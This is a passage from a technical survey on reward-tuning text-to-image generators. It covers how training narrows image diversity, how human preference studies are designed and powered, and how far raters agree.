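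Low precision means the generator makes pictures unlike those in the reference set, and low recall means it no longer covers everything in that set.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features from Inception, an image classifier:

FID = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ_ref − 2(Σ Σ_ref)^½)

A lower value means a closer match. With only one feature, the measure reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Moving the mean by 1 therefore adds as much as cutting the standard deviation from 2 to 1, and you can't tell from the total which happened.

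### Variety within one prompt and across prompts

A designer who wants alternatives for one poster needs variety within a prompt, meaning different pictures from the same request. Variety across prompts means that different requests lead to different-looking pictures. A generator that always returned the same picture for a given prompt could have plenty of variety across prompts but none within them. *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (Arabzadeh, Diaz and He, 2024) points out that a generator that makes only one picture for each class of object gets a perfect Inception Score, a measure that preceded FID.

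Pooling pictures from many prompts mixes diversity within each prompt with diversity between prompts. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* draws 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts and reports a Vendi score of 79 for the base model. The 40 pictures from a single prompt can't score above 40, so the 79 must include differences between prompts. The same study's DreamSim score is calculated for each prompt separately and then averaged.

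*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the DivGenBench benchmark to measure several kinds of variety separately. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each row below.

| Aspect | What the prompts vary | Measure | Pictures compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Age, ethnicity, gender, facial features | Average similarity of face-recognition features (lower means more variety) | Across prompts |
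| Style | 27 art styles | Range of real paintings that the generated ones most resemble, relative to the range for a held-out set of real paintings | Across prompts |
| Layout | Type and number of objects | 1 minus the average overlap of object positions | Within a prompt |
| Tone | Saturation, contrast, brightness | Sum of the standard deviations of these three | Across prompts |

Three of the four measures overlap with prompt matching. If a generator makes a glossy photograph when the prompt asks for a Cubist painting, it reduces the variety of styles and also fails to match the prompt. A good single-image score could detect that failure. The layout measure doesn't overlap in this way, because every picture of three boats can match the prompt even if the boats are always in the same places.

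### High scores from fewer kinds of picture

Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1, a version of HPSv2, using three methods: Flow-GRPO, the similar DanceGRPO, and their own D²-Align. D²-Align first freezes the generator and learns a correction to the reward model's representation of the prompt, meant to cancel the reward model's biases. It then trains the generator on the corrected reward.

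| Measure | Base model | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 (training reward) | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.361 | 0.343 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.703 | 1.664 | 1.771 |
| Q-Align (image quality) | 4.922 | 4.969 | 4.930 | 4.969 |
| PickScore | 0.240 | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.246 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.417 | 5.888 | 6.068 | 6.450 |
| CLIP score | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.293 | 0.323 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.522 | 0.636 |
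| Face similarity (lower is more varied) | 0.280 | 0.391 | 0.348 | 0.251 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.130 | 0.253 |
| Layout variety | 0.563 | 0.389 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| Tonal variety | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.259 | 0.412 |

A researcher who held out only ImageReward and Q-Align would have concluded that Flow-GRPO improved the generator, even though layout variety fell by 31 percent, tonal variety by 59 percent and style coverage by 75 percent, and faces became more alike. But the aesthetic score, CLIP score and GenEval also fell, so holding out those scores instead would have revealed a problem without any diversity measure.

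D²-Align ended with more variety than the base model on all four measures, but it also raised the training reward less than Flow-GRPO did, so the comparison in the table is uneven. Chen and colleagues also trained with Flow-GRPO on a combination of HPS-v2.1 and CLIP, and that run is a fairer comparison because it reached the same HPS score as D²-Align, 0.343. Its layout variety was 0.506 and its tonal variety 0.316. D²-Align still did better, although the two runs had different training rewards.

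People could see the loss of variety. Twenty evaluators compared sets of pictures from the base model and four trained versions, and chose the set that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose the base model 26.7 percent of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7 percent. For style, the figures were 18.2 and 8.6 percent.

*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split for Stable Diffusion 3, comparing several methods with CLIP score as the training reward. With one method, ORW-CFM-W2, ImageReward rose from 0.97 to 1.22 and PickScore from 20.81 to 20.97, while the mean pairwise distance in CLIP features fell from 5.08 to 3.86. The standard errors of the two distances over three seeds were 0.52 and 0.37, so the fall is likely but not certain. With RAFT, the distance dropped to 1.85, but ImageReward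 and PickScore also dropped sharply, so the single-image scores were enough to reveal the damage.

He et al. measured diversity as the mean pairwise distance between images' DINOv3 features. Their base model scored 21.84. After training on GenEval without a KL penalty, diversity fell to 15.6, a larger relative drop than in any held-out score except HPSv3. Diversity was 19.98 with their selective penalty alone and 24.95 with the full GARDO method, which was higher than the base model's score.

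That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because GARDO gives extra weight to high-reward images that are far from their nearest neighbor in DINOv3 features, and the evaluation appears to use the same features. A diversity measure, like a reward model, is no longer held out once it is used in training. The text-rendering runs show more clearly what single-image scores miss. With the selective penalty but no diversity bonus, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIPScore stayed at or slightly above the base model's level, while diversity fell to 19.89.

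### Reading a reward-diversity curve

Researchers often plot reward on the horizontal axis and diversity on the vertical axis, with one point per checkpoint. The base model is usually at the upper left, and training moves the generator down and to the right. Readers can compare two methods by checking which curve is higher at a given reward level, or which is further right at a given diversity level. One method dominates another if its curve is higher at every reward level that both reach.

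*Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports these results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore, with the reward rescaled to between 0 and 1. GRPO is the general algorithm behind Flow-GRPO. CADS adds noise to the prompt's representation during image generation, without any training.

| Generator | Reward | DreamSim distance | CLIP distance | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.265 | 0.748 | 0.268 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
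| CADS | 0.232 | 0.781 | 0.290 | 0.66 | 83.2 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.111 | 0.20 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.110 | 0.29 | 43.7 |
| GARDO | 0.618 | 0.457 | 0.126 | 0.27 | 42.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.143 | 0.30 | 44.9 |

Adding a KL penalty to GRPO increased DreamSim diversity but lowered reward. An earlier checkpoint of plain GRPO might have had the same tradeoff, so this comparison doesn't show that the penalty helps. GARDO beat plain GRPO on both reward and diversity, which early stopping couldn't explain.

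DRIFT, the study's own method, generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a group of similar ones. It also adds noise to the prompt's representation during training and gives a bonus to pictures that differ from the others. The study reports 3.9 to 81.4 percent more diversity than the average rival at matched reward, and 14.4 to 56.5 percent more reward at matched diversity. However, these percentages come straight from tables in which DRIFT leads on both reward and diversity. The study's protocol picks separate checkpoints for the two comparisons, so DRIFT's row may combine results from two checkpoints rather than describe a single generator.

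All the rewards in this table are training rewards, so a method could move to the right on the horizontal axis by exploiting PickScore's errors and still appear to dominate. Plotting a held-out reward against diversity would be a better test.

Higher reward doesn't always mean less variety. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), the standard policy-gradient method PPO had the lowest diversity on all four animal prompts tested. A variant called LOOP achieved both higher reward and more diversity, and generating more images per prompt during training improved both.

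Curves can take a lot of compute to produce. Jena and colleagues needed a separate 32-GPU-hour training run for each strength of the KL penalty. They also couldn't reuse the settings across models, since a strength of 10 worked well for SDXL but broke Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. Their remedy changes only how the finished model generates pictures. It follows the base model in the early denoising steps, which determine the kind of picture, and moves toward the trained model in the later steps, which add detail.

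### Do people prefer varied sets?

Arabzadeh and colleagues showed annotators two sets of eight pictures for the same prompt, each set from a different generator. The annotators imagined that two designers had made the sets for a project presentation, and rated on a five-point scale whose set they would rather show their coworkers. Three people judged each of the 4,500 pairs of sets.

All three annotators gave the same answer for about 60 percent of the pairs when the prompts were captions or longer descriptions of photographs, but for only 28.5 percent when real users had written the prompts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for the captions, 0.58 for the descriptions and 0.33 for the users' prompts. If the annotators only had to agree on which set was better, or that the two were equal, full agreement on the users' prompts rose to 45.8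 percent.

The researchers then tested whether automatic measures could predict people's choices on the pairs with full agreement. Plain pairwise diversity matched those choices only 42 to 53 percent of the time, and the agreement wasn't statistically significant on any comparison. People evidently didn't choose a set just because its pictures differed from one another.

The measures that Arabzadeh and colleagues designed instead imitate someone looking through the set. One of them is

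score = Σ γ^(i−1) × relevance(xᵢ) × novelty(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th picture the person looks at and γ, set to 0.9, makes later pictures count for less. Relevance is the picture's similarity to an example known to suit the prompt. Novelty is 1 minus its highest similarity to any picture already seen, so a second copy adds almost nothing, and neither does an unusual but irrelevant picture.

Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that including novelty improves agreement with people, but their results are mixed. When they compared one generator with the smaller version of another, including novelty raised agreement from 55.3 to 61.2 percent for the captions but lowered it from 64.1 to 58.8 percent for the longer descriptions. This may be because a detailed description leaves less room for useful variety. They also compared different generators, rather than one generator before and after reward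 training, so their results don't show how much people mind the collapse that training causes.

### When is less variety a bad sign?

Users want some loss of variety. If a prompt asks for three red cubes in a row and the base model often draws two or five, its mistakes add to its measured variety. Zhai and colleagues proved that raising the minimum acceptable reward never increases variety, because fewer pictures qualify. Their proof applies to diversity measures that can't rise when the range of possible pictures shrinks. Bhatnagar's trained generator made fewer distinct pictures per prompt than its base model but got more of them right.

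DivGenBench's layout measure can score a counting error as variety. It calculates the similarity of two pictures by dividing the overlap between their objects by the larger of the two object counts. If one picture has two boats and another has the same two boats in the same places plus two extra ones, the similarity is 2/4 and the variety is 0.5, all of it due to the extra boats.

Noise and artifacts can raise measured variety too. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* caps DRIFT's diversity bonus because noisy or low-quality pictures can earn a large one, and He and colleagues give theirs only to pictures with above-average reward. Adding reward and diversity into one total doesn't solve the problem, because enough diversity can then pay for a bad picture. Zhai and colleagues instead weight each pair by the quality of both pictures:

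D = Σ qᵢqⱼdᵢⱼ / Σ qᵢqⱼ

Here q is close to 1 for a high-reward picture and close to 0 for a low-reward one. Suppose three good pictures are at a distance of 0.1 from one another, and a fourth is noise at a distance of 0.9 from each. The plain average of the pairwise distances is 0.5. If the noisy picture has a q of 0.1 and the others have a q of 1, the weighted average is only 0.17. But the weights come from a reward model, so a bad picture that the model wrongly scores highly still counts in full.

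FID and recall have a different problem when the base model supplies the reference pictures, because any departure from it then worsens the score. CADS increased both the DreamSim distance and the Vendi score in the table above, yet its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.66. On a larger set of 100 prompts, FID favored GRPO with a KL penalty (18.1) over DRIFT (22.1), although DRIFT's DreamSim distance was much larger (0.627 against 0.472). For this reason, Jena and colleagues proposed a "spectral distance" that ignores a shift away from the base model and compares only how spread out the pictures are. FID also ignores which picture belongs to which prompt, so shuffling the pictures among the prompts would leave it unchanged.

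Diversity measured with CLIP features may not be independent of the training reward, because PickScore and HPSv2 are built on CLIP. Training on either one could change CLIP distances more or less than it changes what people see. The results show no consistent distortion. After GRPO training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore, CLIP distance fell by 59 percent and DreamSim distance by 49 percent. After GRPO training of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv2, CLIP distance fell by 33 percent and DreamSim distance by 40 percent. DreamSim also contains CLIP features, so it is only a partial check. The DINOv3 results and DivGenBench's tonal measure, which uses plain pixel values, are better evidence that the loss of variety is real.

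Diversity measures can rank the same methods differently. In the HPSv2 runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GARDO had a larger DreamSim distance than GRPO (0.410 against 0.387) but a lower Vendi score (31.7 against 33.8). These numbers also don't show what has disappeared from the images, such as the non-White subjects in Abdel Magid and colleagues' audit.

### Does variety fall before held-out scores do?

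There are reasons to expect diversity to fall before held-out scores do. In the formula with the KL penalty, probability starts to concentrate as soon as the reward has any influence, even if the reward is accurate. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* found that the region of DreamSim space covered by the generator's pictures shrank steadily throughout GRPO training. Held-out scores often rise at first and fall later, as PickScore did in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*.

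But these observations come from different runs, and none of the experiments above tracks diversity and held-out scores together from the start of training to show which falls first. In Chen and colleagues' Flow-GRPO results, diversity was well below the base model's while ImageReward was still above the base model's. But other held-out scores had also fallen by then, and a single checkpoint can't show which fell first. In one of He and colleagues' text-rendering runs, diversity fell from 21.60 to 21.03 between steps 600 and 1,400, and ImageReward fell from 0.92 to 0.87 over the same period.

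Diversity need not fall early. With an ordinary KL penalty, He and colleagues' GenEval run ended with all five held-out scores above the base model's and diversity almost unchanged, at 21.73. Even if diversity usually falls first, it may also fall in successful training, so a developer couldn't use the fall alone to decide when to stop. To find a useful warning level, researchers would need to measure diversity among images from the same prompt at every checkpoint, separately for open-ended and specific prompts, and ask people when they start to prefer the base model's sets of images.

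## How are reward-tuned generators tested on people?

Researchers usually test a reward-tuned generator on people by showing them its pictures beside the base model's and asking which are better. The result depends not only on the generators but also on the wording of the question, the choice of pictures and the number of prompts. Most of these tests leave out versions of the generator from earlier in training, so they can show whether training helped overall but not whether it went on too long.

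### What do the raters do?

| Protocol | Rater's task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired choice | Pick the better of two pictures | Win rate | Doesn't show why a picture won |
| Good-same-bad | Call the new picture better, about the same or worse | Share better minus share worse | The net figure hides the number of ties |
| Best of several | Pick one of three or more pictures | Share of votes | Similar pictures split the vote |
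| Rating scale | Grade one picture, often from 1 to 5 | Average grade | Raters use the scale differently |
| Public arena | Vote between two anonymous generators | Elo-type score | Opponents and prompts vary |

The question put to raters determines what a paired choice measures. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) compared four generators for Rapidata, a company that sells human judgments. They asked raters which picture they preferred, which was more plausible and had "fewer odd or impossible-looking things", and which better matched the prompt. Raters saw the prompt only for the last question. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came last on preference and prompt match but second on plausibility, even though an error had spoiled its pictures for 19 of the 282 prompts.

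A single question also leaves each rater to decide how much a missing object matters compared with an ugly color. For *Alchemist* (2025), three trained assessors therefore compared each pair separately on prompt match, looks, richness of detail and defects. In the human study for *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), raters judging prompt match had a checklist and were told to ignore style. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead set the priorities in advance. Annotators comparing pairs to provide labels for a reward model had to consider prompt match first, then distorted shapes, then texture, and looks last.

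Good-same-bad adds the option of a tie. If G, S and B are the numbers of better, same and worse verdicts, the score is:

GSB = (G − B) / (G + S + B)

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this score to test a generator they had tuned by sending gradients through their own reward model. Professional annotators compared its pictures with the untuned generator's on 400 prompts, without knowing which was which. The score was 41.3 percent, which is a win rate of about 71 percent if a tie counts as half a win.

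The 400 prompts are enough to show that the improvement is real. The margin of error would be at most about 9 points if each prompt supplied an independent verdict. But Jin and colleagues report only the net figure, not the numbers of wins, ties and losses, so readers can't tell how often training made the picture worse. The tuned picture could have been worse on 29 percent of prompts, if there were no ties, or on none, if it was better on 41 percent and about the same on the rest. People also judged only one tuned version, so an earlier one might have looked better, even though the reward model's scores rose over 10,000 training steps.

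In a best-of-several test, the base model's share of the votes matters more than the chance level. *AutoRubric-T2I* describes a test in which 30 graduate students each chose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. The pictures came from the base model, a generator trained on an ordinary reward model, and two generators trained on written rules, one of which used the paper's own method. The generator trained with the paper's method got 44.8 percent of the 600 votes, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

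The paper doesn't report how the other 55.2 percent divided, so we can't tell how far the new generator beat the base model. The lead could be small, as in Wang, Chen and colleagues' test, where GDRO's share was also well above chance but barely larger than the base model's. The breakdown could also have given direct evidence of overoptimization, if it showed that people liked the generator trained on the ordinary reward model less than the base model.

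### Ratings and questions about defects

With ratings, researchers can place many checkpoints on one scale without comparing every pair, but raters have to interpret the scale the same way. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) found that crowd workers agreed more when the questions and labels were specific. For example, they agreed more on whether a picture looked real or AI-generated than on its general quality.

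The choice of workers also changed the results. Workers selected only for age and experience gave pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 an average of 3.81 out of 5 for realism. Workers with "Master" status, which Amazon's crowdsourcing site grants for good performance, gave the same pictures 2.65. Real photographs got 4.78 from the first group and 4.58 from the Masters, so the gap between real and generated pictures was about twice as large with the Masters. The first group also worked about twice as fast, and Otani and colleagues suspect its members weren't paying attention. Inattentive raters could also miss a loss of quality.

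Jin and colleagues tied scores more closely to examples when labeling pictures for their reward model. Each score on each of four scales had 15 to 20 example pictures. Annotators then compared pictures for the same prompt and could raise or lower a score by half a point.

For defects, raters can mark the flawed areas instead of grading the whole picture. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, had six annotators do both on pictures from three generators. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.39 for the grades and 0.82 for the share of the picture that annotators marked. Large disagreements fell from 62 percent of the pictures to none. This drop is less impressive if the cutoff was 40 percent of the range for both methods, because the shares marked by two annotators would then have to differ by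 40 percent of the picture's area to count as a large disagreement.

The marked area is also a poor measure of how serious a defect is. A sixth finger may cover less than 1 percent of a picture and still ruin it, while a slightly blurred background may cover half. The marks are probably more useful for finding which defects appear during training than for ranking checkpoints.

### How do public arenas turn votes into scores?

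In a public arena, visitors write a prompt, see pictures from two anonymous generators and vote for one. Each generator meets many opponents, and the site summarizes the votes in one score per generator. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of D points predicts this win rate:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent.

Xu and colleagues report that the score of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 rose from 1115 to 1193 after reward training. A 78-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 61 percent against the old version. The score rose in all eight categories, with the largest gain, 93 points, in 3D modeling. But Xu and colleagues give no vote counts or margins of error, so the differences between categories could be due to chance. The tested version had also gone through a further stage, which merged one generator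 trained to make pictures with another trained to edit them, so the 78-point gain reflects the whole procedure, including the merger.

### What do papers leave out?

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, mainly from 2017 to 2022. Seventeen of them had no human evaluation. The table shows how many of the other 20 reported each detail.

| Detail | Papers out of 20 |
|---|---|
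| Number of samples | 18 |
| Number of raters | 11 |
| Instructions to raters | 5 |
| Ratings per sample | 4 |
| Pay | 3 |
| Raters' qualifications | 2 |
| Agreement between raters | 0 |

Some recent papers describe their human evaluations in much more detail. *TerraVis* (2026) states that three crowd workers rated each picture for about 8 cents per rating, shows the rating page and reports inter-rater agreement. *KnowVis* (2026) describes the raters' training and entrance test, and reports their agreement before anyone reviewed the discrepancies. But both papers are about evaluation. *AutoRubric-T2I*, which introduces a new reward, gives the numbers of raters and prompts, a screenshot and a confidence interval, but no breakdown of the votes. Jin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues give less detail about their human results. Reporting seems to have improved more in papers about evaluation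 than in papers about training, though these are too few papers to replace a new survey.

Otani and colleagues' human ratings are an early sign that optimizing a generator for a score can inflate that score. Lafite, an older generator trained using CLIP, got a CLIPScore of 0.82, above the 0.76 of real photographs with their own captions. But people rated Lafite 3.73 out of 5 for prompt match and the photographs 4.78. The study had no version of Lafite trained without CLIP, so it can't show how much of the inflation came from the training.

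### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose people prefer the tuned generator's picture 55 percent of the time. A researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this, using the usual two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The required number of independent comparisons is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level, the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance, and the 0.05 is the distance from an even split. The number rises steeply as the generators get closer:

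| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

Small human studies make a turning point hard to find, because checkpoints just before and just after it should look almost equally good. A study with 100 comparisons has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if one generator wins about 64 percent of the time. If such a study finds no significant difference, training may still have done moderate harm.

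Otani and colleagues tested how many prompts a human evaluation needs by repeatedly drawing random subsets from 1,000 rated prompts. With few prompts, the ranking of four generators often changed by chance. They recommend more than 500 samples in one part of the paper and more than 100 prompts in another. Either could be right, since the number needed depends on how much the generators differ. Those four differed widely, with average realism ratings from 1.77 to 3.09, so comparing two checkpoints from one training run would probably require more prompts.

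### Why 600 votes on 20 prompts are not 600 observations

*AutoRubric-T2I* reports a 95 percent interval of 40.7 to 48.9 for its 44.8 percent vote share, which is roughly the interval for 600 independent votes. But the votes were not independent, because 30 people voted on the same four pictures for each of the 20 prompts. If one generator happened to make an especially good picture for a prompt, many of those 30 votes would go to it. A new set of 20 prompts could therefore give a noticeably different result, even with the same voters.

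A standard correction for this is:

effective number of votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of votes per prompt, and ρ measures how similar the votes on one prompt are. The 600 votes count as 600 independent votes if ρ is 0, but as only 20 if ρ is 1, which means everyone votes the same way on each prompt.

The paper doesn't report ρ. If, for example, the new generator's underlying share of the vote varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, ρ would be about 0.2. The 600 votes would then give only as much information as about 88 independent votes (600 / 6.8), and the interval would run from roughly 34 to 55 percent. It would still exclude 25 percent, so the new generator probably did get more than a quarter of the votes, but the result would be much less precise than the published interval implies.

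Recruiting more students would barely help. With 20 prompts and ρ at 0.2, even a million votes would give no more information than 100 independent ones. Adding prompts helps much more, as the table shows for a study that needs the equivalent of 780 independent comparisons.

| Votes per prompt | Prompts needed | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 780 | about 780 |
| 5 | about 280 | about 1,400 |
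| 30 | about 180 | about 5,300 |

The same limit applies to very large studies. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen collected more than 2 million votes, including about 117,000 on each question for each pair of generators. Those 117,000 came from only 282 prompts, so if ρ is 0.2 they would be equivalent to about 1,400 independent votes, which is still enough for most purposes.

The correction also doesn't account for the choice of raters. The same 30 students voted on every prompt, so any taste they share affects the whole result. Adding prompts wouldn't remove that error, so a researcher who wants to know what people in general prefer also needs a varied group of raters.

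### Training FLUX.2-dev on Arena's votes

Arena's October 2026 study used both automatic judges and a large human test. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev for 150 steps on different rewards and saved a checkpoint every 30 steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each checkpoint with the base model on 1,000 prompts from Arena's users, judging every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 was a second judge.

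When the researchers trained on Arena's reward model alone, the reward kept rising, but the win rate with Gemini as judge never exceeded 50.7 percent and later fell. Training on PickScore alone gave a win rate below 50 percent from the first checkpoint. In both runs, Gemini judged the base model better at matching the prompt, increasingly so as training continued. In the run on Arena's reward model, the visual quality of the tuned model's pictures did not decline. An overall verdict combines prompt match and visual quality, so a separate question about prompt match would have revealed the problem sooner.

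The table gives win rates against the base model for the best of the five checkpoints, except in the last row, which is for a merged generator.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Several public rewards | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Checklist of requested content | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Arena's reward model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Arena's reward model and two checklists | 64.2% | 56.1% |
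| The same, with detectors for reward hacking | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Merger of the two generators above | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The first row follows a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with GenEval and text rendering added in some stages. Gemini and GPT-5.4 both clearly preferred the base model to the model trained this way. They disagreed about which single preference reward was better to train on. Gemini favored Arena's reward model over PickScore, while GPT-5.4 favored PickScore by 10 points. No people judged these checkpoints, so the decline in quality reflects Gemini's verdicts, and people might have placed the turning point elsewhere.

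The more successful recipe adds a checklist of the prompt's requirements and, for prompts that leave little room for invention, another of things the picture should not contain. Ban, Hsu and colleagues then examined 205 cases in which the resulting generator had failed. The two recurring faults were unrequested, meaningless text and photographic realism where the prompt specified another style, such as storybook illustration.

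The researchers built a detector for each fault and trained a second generator with them. When a detector found its fault in a picture, it canceled any above-average preference score, but a picture without faults received no bonus. When the researchers instead rewarded fault-free pictures directly, the win rate with Gemini as judge was only 52.6 percent. Finally, they averaged the weight changes of the generators trained with and without detectors.

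The researchers entered this merged generator in Arena's live, blind votes. It scored 1202 ± 13, against 1133 ± 14 for the base model. That 69-point lead implies a win rate of about 60 percent. If the margins are 95 percent intervals and the errors are independent, the plausible range is about 57 to 62 percent. Gemini's 66 percent is above that range, and GPT-5.4's 57 percent is at its lower edge.

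GPT-5.4 is not always the better judge. The researchers also trained Ideogram 4, another image generator, with the preference reward, the two checklists and a text-rendering reward. It gained about 20 points in live votes, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53 percent. Its win rate was 55 percent with Gemini as the judge and 62 percent with GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 was much further from the human result this time.

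The judges and the live votes might differ for several reasons. The 60 percent is predicted from arena votes against a pool of opponents, not measured in a direct contest between the tuned generator and its base model. The formula predicts every matchup from one score per generator, which may be inaccurate if the tuned generator does unusually well against certain styles. The prompts also differed, because the researchers had removed very short, non-English and obscure ones from the judges' set.

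The researchers also used Gemini to choose the checkpoints, on the same 1,000 prompts for which they report its win rates. This biases the win rates upward, but if all five checkpoints were equally good, the average increase would be at most about 1.4 points. Gemini may have influenced the result more through the design of the recipe, since the researchers used its verdicts to compare many variants. Other Gemini models also wrote the checklist questions used in training. On 791 prompts not used to choose checkpoints, the merged generator's win rate as judged by Gemini was 60.1 percent. Ban, Hsu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to simpler prompts, which is plausible.

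The live votes are the study's best evidence that the full recipe produced pictures people prefer. But they aren't a fully independent check, because Arena's reward model was trained on earlier votes from the same site. If Arena's visitors tend to overlook some defect, the reward model may not penalize it, and new visitors' votes would not reveal the problem.

### Designing a test that can find the turning point

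Testing for overoptimization requires people to judge successive checkpoints from one training run. Ban, Hsu and colleagues' live test included two tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev, but they came from different stages of the recipe. Wang, Chen and colleagues came closer by including two Flow-GRPO checkpoints in their best-of-four test. The later checkpoint got fewer than half as many votes as the earlier one.

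Comparing an early checkpoint directly with a late one is more efficient than comparing each with the base model. Suppose the early checkpoint beats the base model 60 percent of the time and the late one beats it 55 percent of the time. Showing that these win rates differ takes about 3,070 comparisons in total, if the two groups of comparisons are independent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the early checkpoint should beat the late one about 55 percent of the time, and about 750 direct comparisons are enough to detect that. Researchers still need some comparisons with the base model to find out whether the late checkpoint is worse than no reward training.

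Human evaluation can be affordable. Comparing five checkpoints with the base model at 780 comparisons each takes 3,900 judgments. At 8 cents each, the rate paid per rating in *TerraVis*, they would cost about $310 before platform fees, although careful comparisons of two pictures may deserve higher pay.

Raters also need full-size pictures and enough time to examine them. Bent fingers and garbled letters can disappear in a thumbnail, while bright color and strong contrast stay visible. Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen collected votes through mobile apps, in sessions of up to three comparisons that took 12.5 seconds on average. That may be enough to choose the more attractive picture, but it is a poor way to look for small defects. Showing four pictures at once can also make defects harder to see if each picture has to be smaller.

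The pictures shown to raters should be random samples, drawn with seeds fixed in advance. Suppose a fifth of a generator's pictures have a serious defect. If a researcher shows only the best of four for each prompt, raters will see a defective picture only when all four are defective, about once in 600 prompts. Selecting pictures by the training reward is worse, because it can favor those that exploit the reward model's errors.

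Finally, raters should answer separate questions about prompt match and defects as well as overall preference. In *TerraVis*, workers said whether a picture visibly violated how the world works before they rated it. A similar yes-or-no question about bent objects, extra limbs or unwanted text would show whether defects become more common from one checkpoint to the next, even while people prefer the tuned pictures overall.

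## Where do human raters disagree, and what kind of gold standard does that leave?

A well-designed human test shows what its raters preferred, but two people shown the same pair of images often choose differently, which limits how accurate any reward model can appear. Raters can also agree because they all favor the same irrelevant feature, so agreement doesn't prove that the standard is good.

### How often do people agree?

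Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Two researchers agreed 71.2 percent of the time, but this rate varied so much that the difference between researchers and annotators may not be real.

The table also includes the datasets behind the other main reward models (HPDv2 for HPSv2, HPDv3 for HPSv3) and two sets of ratings. For EvalMuse-40K, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected scores for how well 40,000 pictures from 20 generators matched their prompts. RichHF-18K comes from *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). In both sets, three people initially rated each picture.

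| Data | Task | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Rank pictures for one prompt | 65.3% between two annotators |
| Pick-a-Pic | Choose between two pictures, or declare a tie | Outsiders scored 68.0% at predicting the user's choice |
| HPDv2 | Rank pictures for one prompt | 78.1% between two annotators |
| HPDv3 | Choose between two pictures | 76.5% "convergence" |
| EvalMuse-40K | Rate prompt match from 1 to 5 | Scores within about a point for 75% of pictures |
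| RichHF-18K | Rate from 1 to 5 | Identical scores for about 25% of samples, within a point for about 85% |

These figures measure different things. The Pick-a-Pic figure compares outsiders with the user, who knew what the picture was for when they didn't, so it doesn't measure agreement between raters. Ma and colleagues report a convergence of only 59.9 percent for HPDv2, so convergence can't be the rate at which two annotators agree.

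Even within one dataset, agreement depends on which images are compared. When Wu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, two annotators agreed 93.1 percent of the time. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0, agreement was 65.2 percent. Two checkpoints on either side of a turning point are probably more like the second pair, so agreement will be low on the comparisons where researchers most need a clear answer.

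### What do kappa and alpha add?

Percentage agreement is easy to understand but includes agreement by chance. Suppose two raters check 100 pictures for defects and each passes 90 of them. If they decided at random, they would still agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

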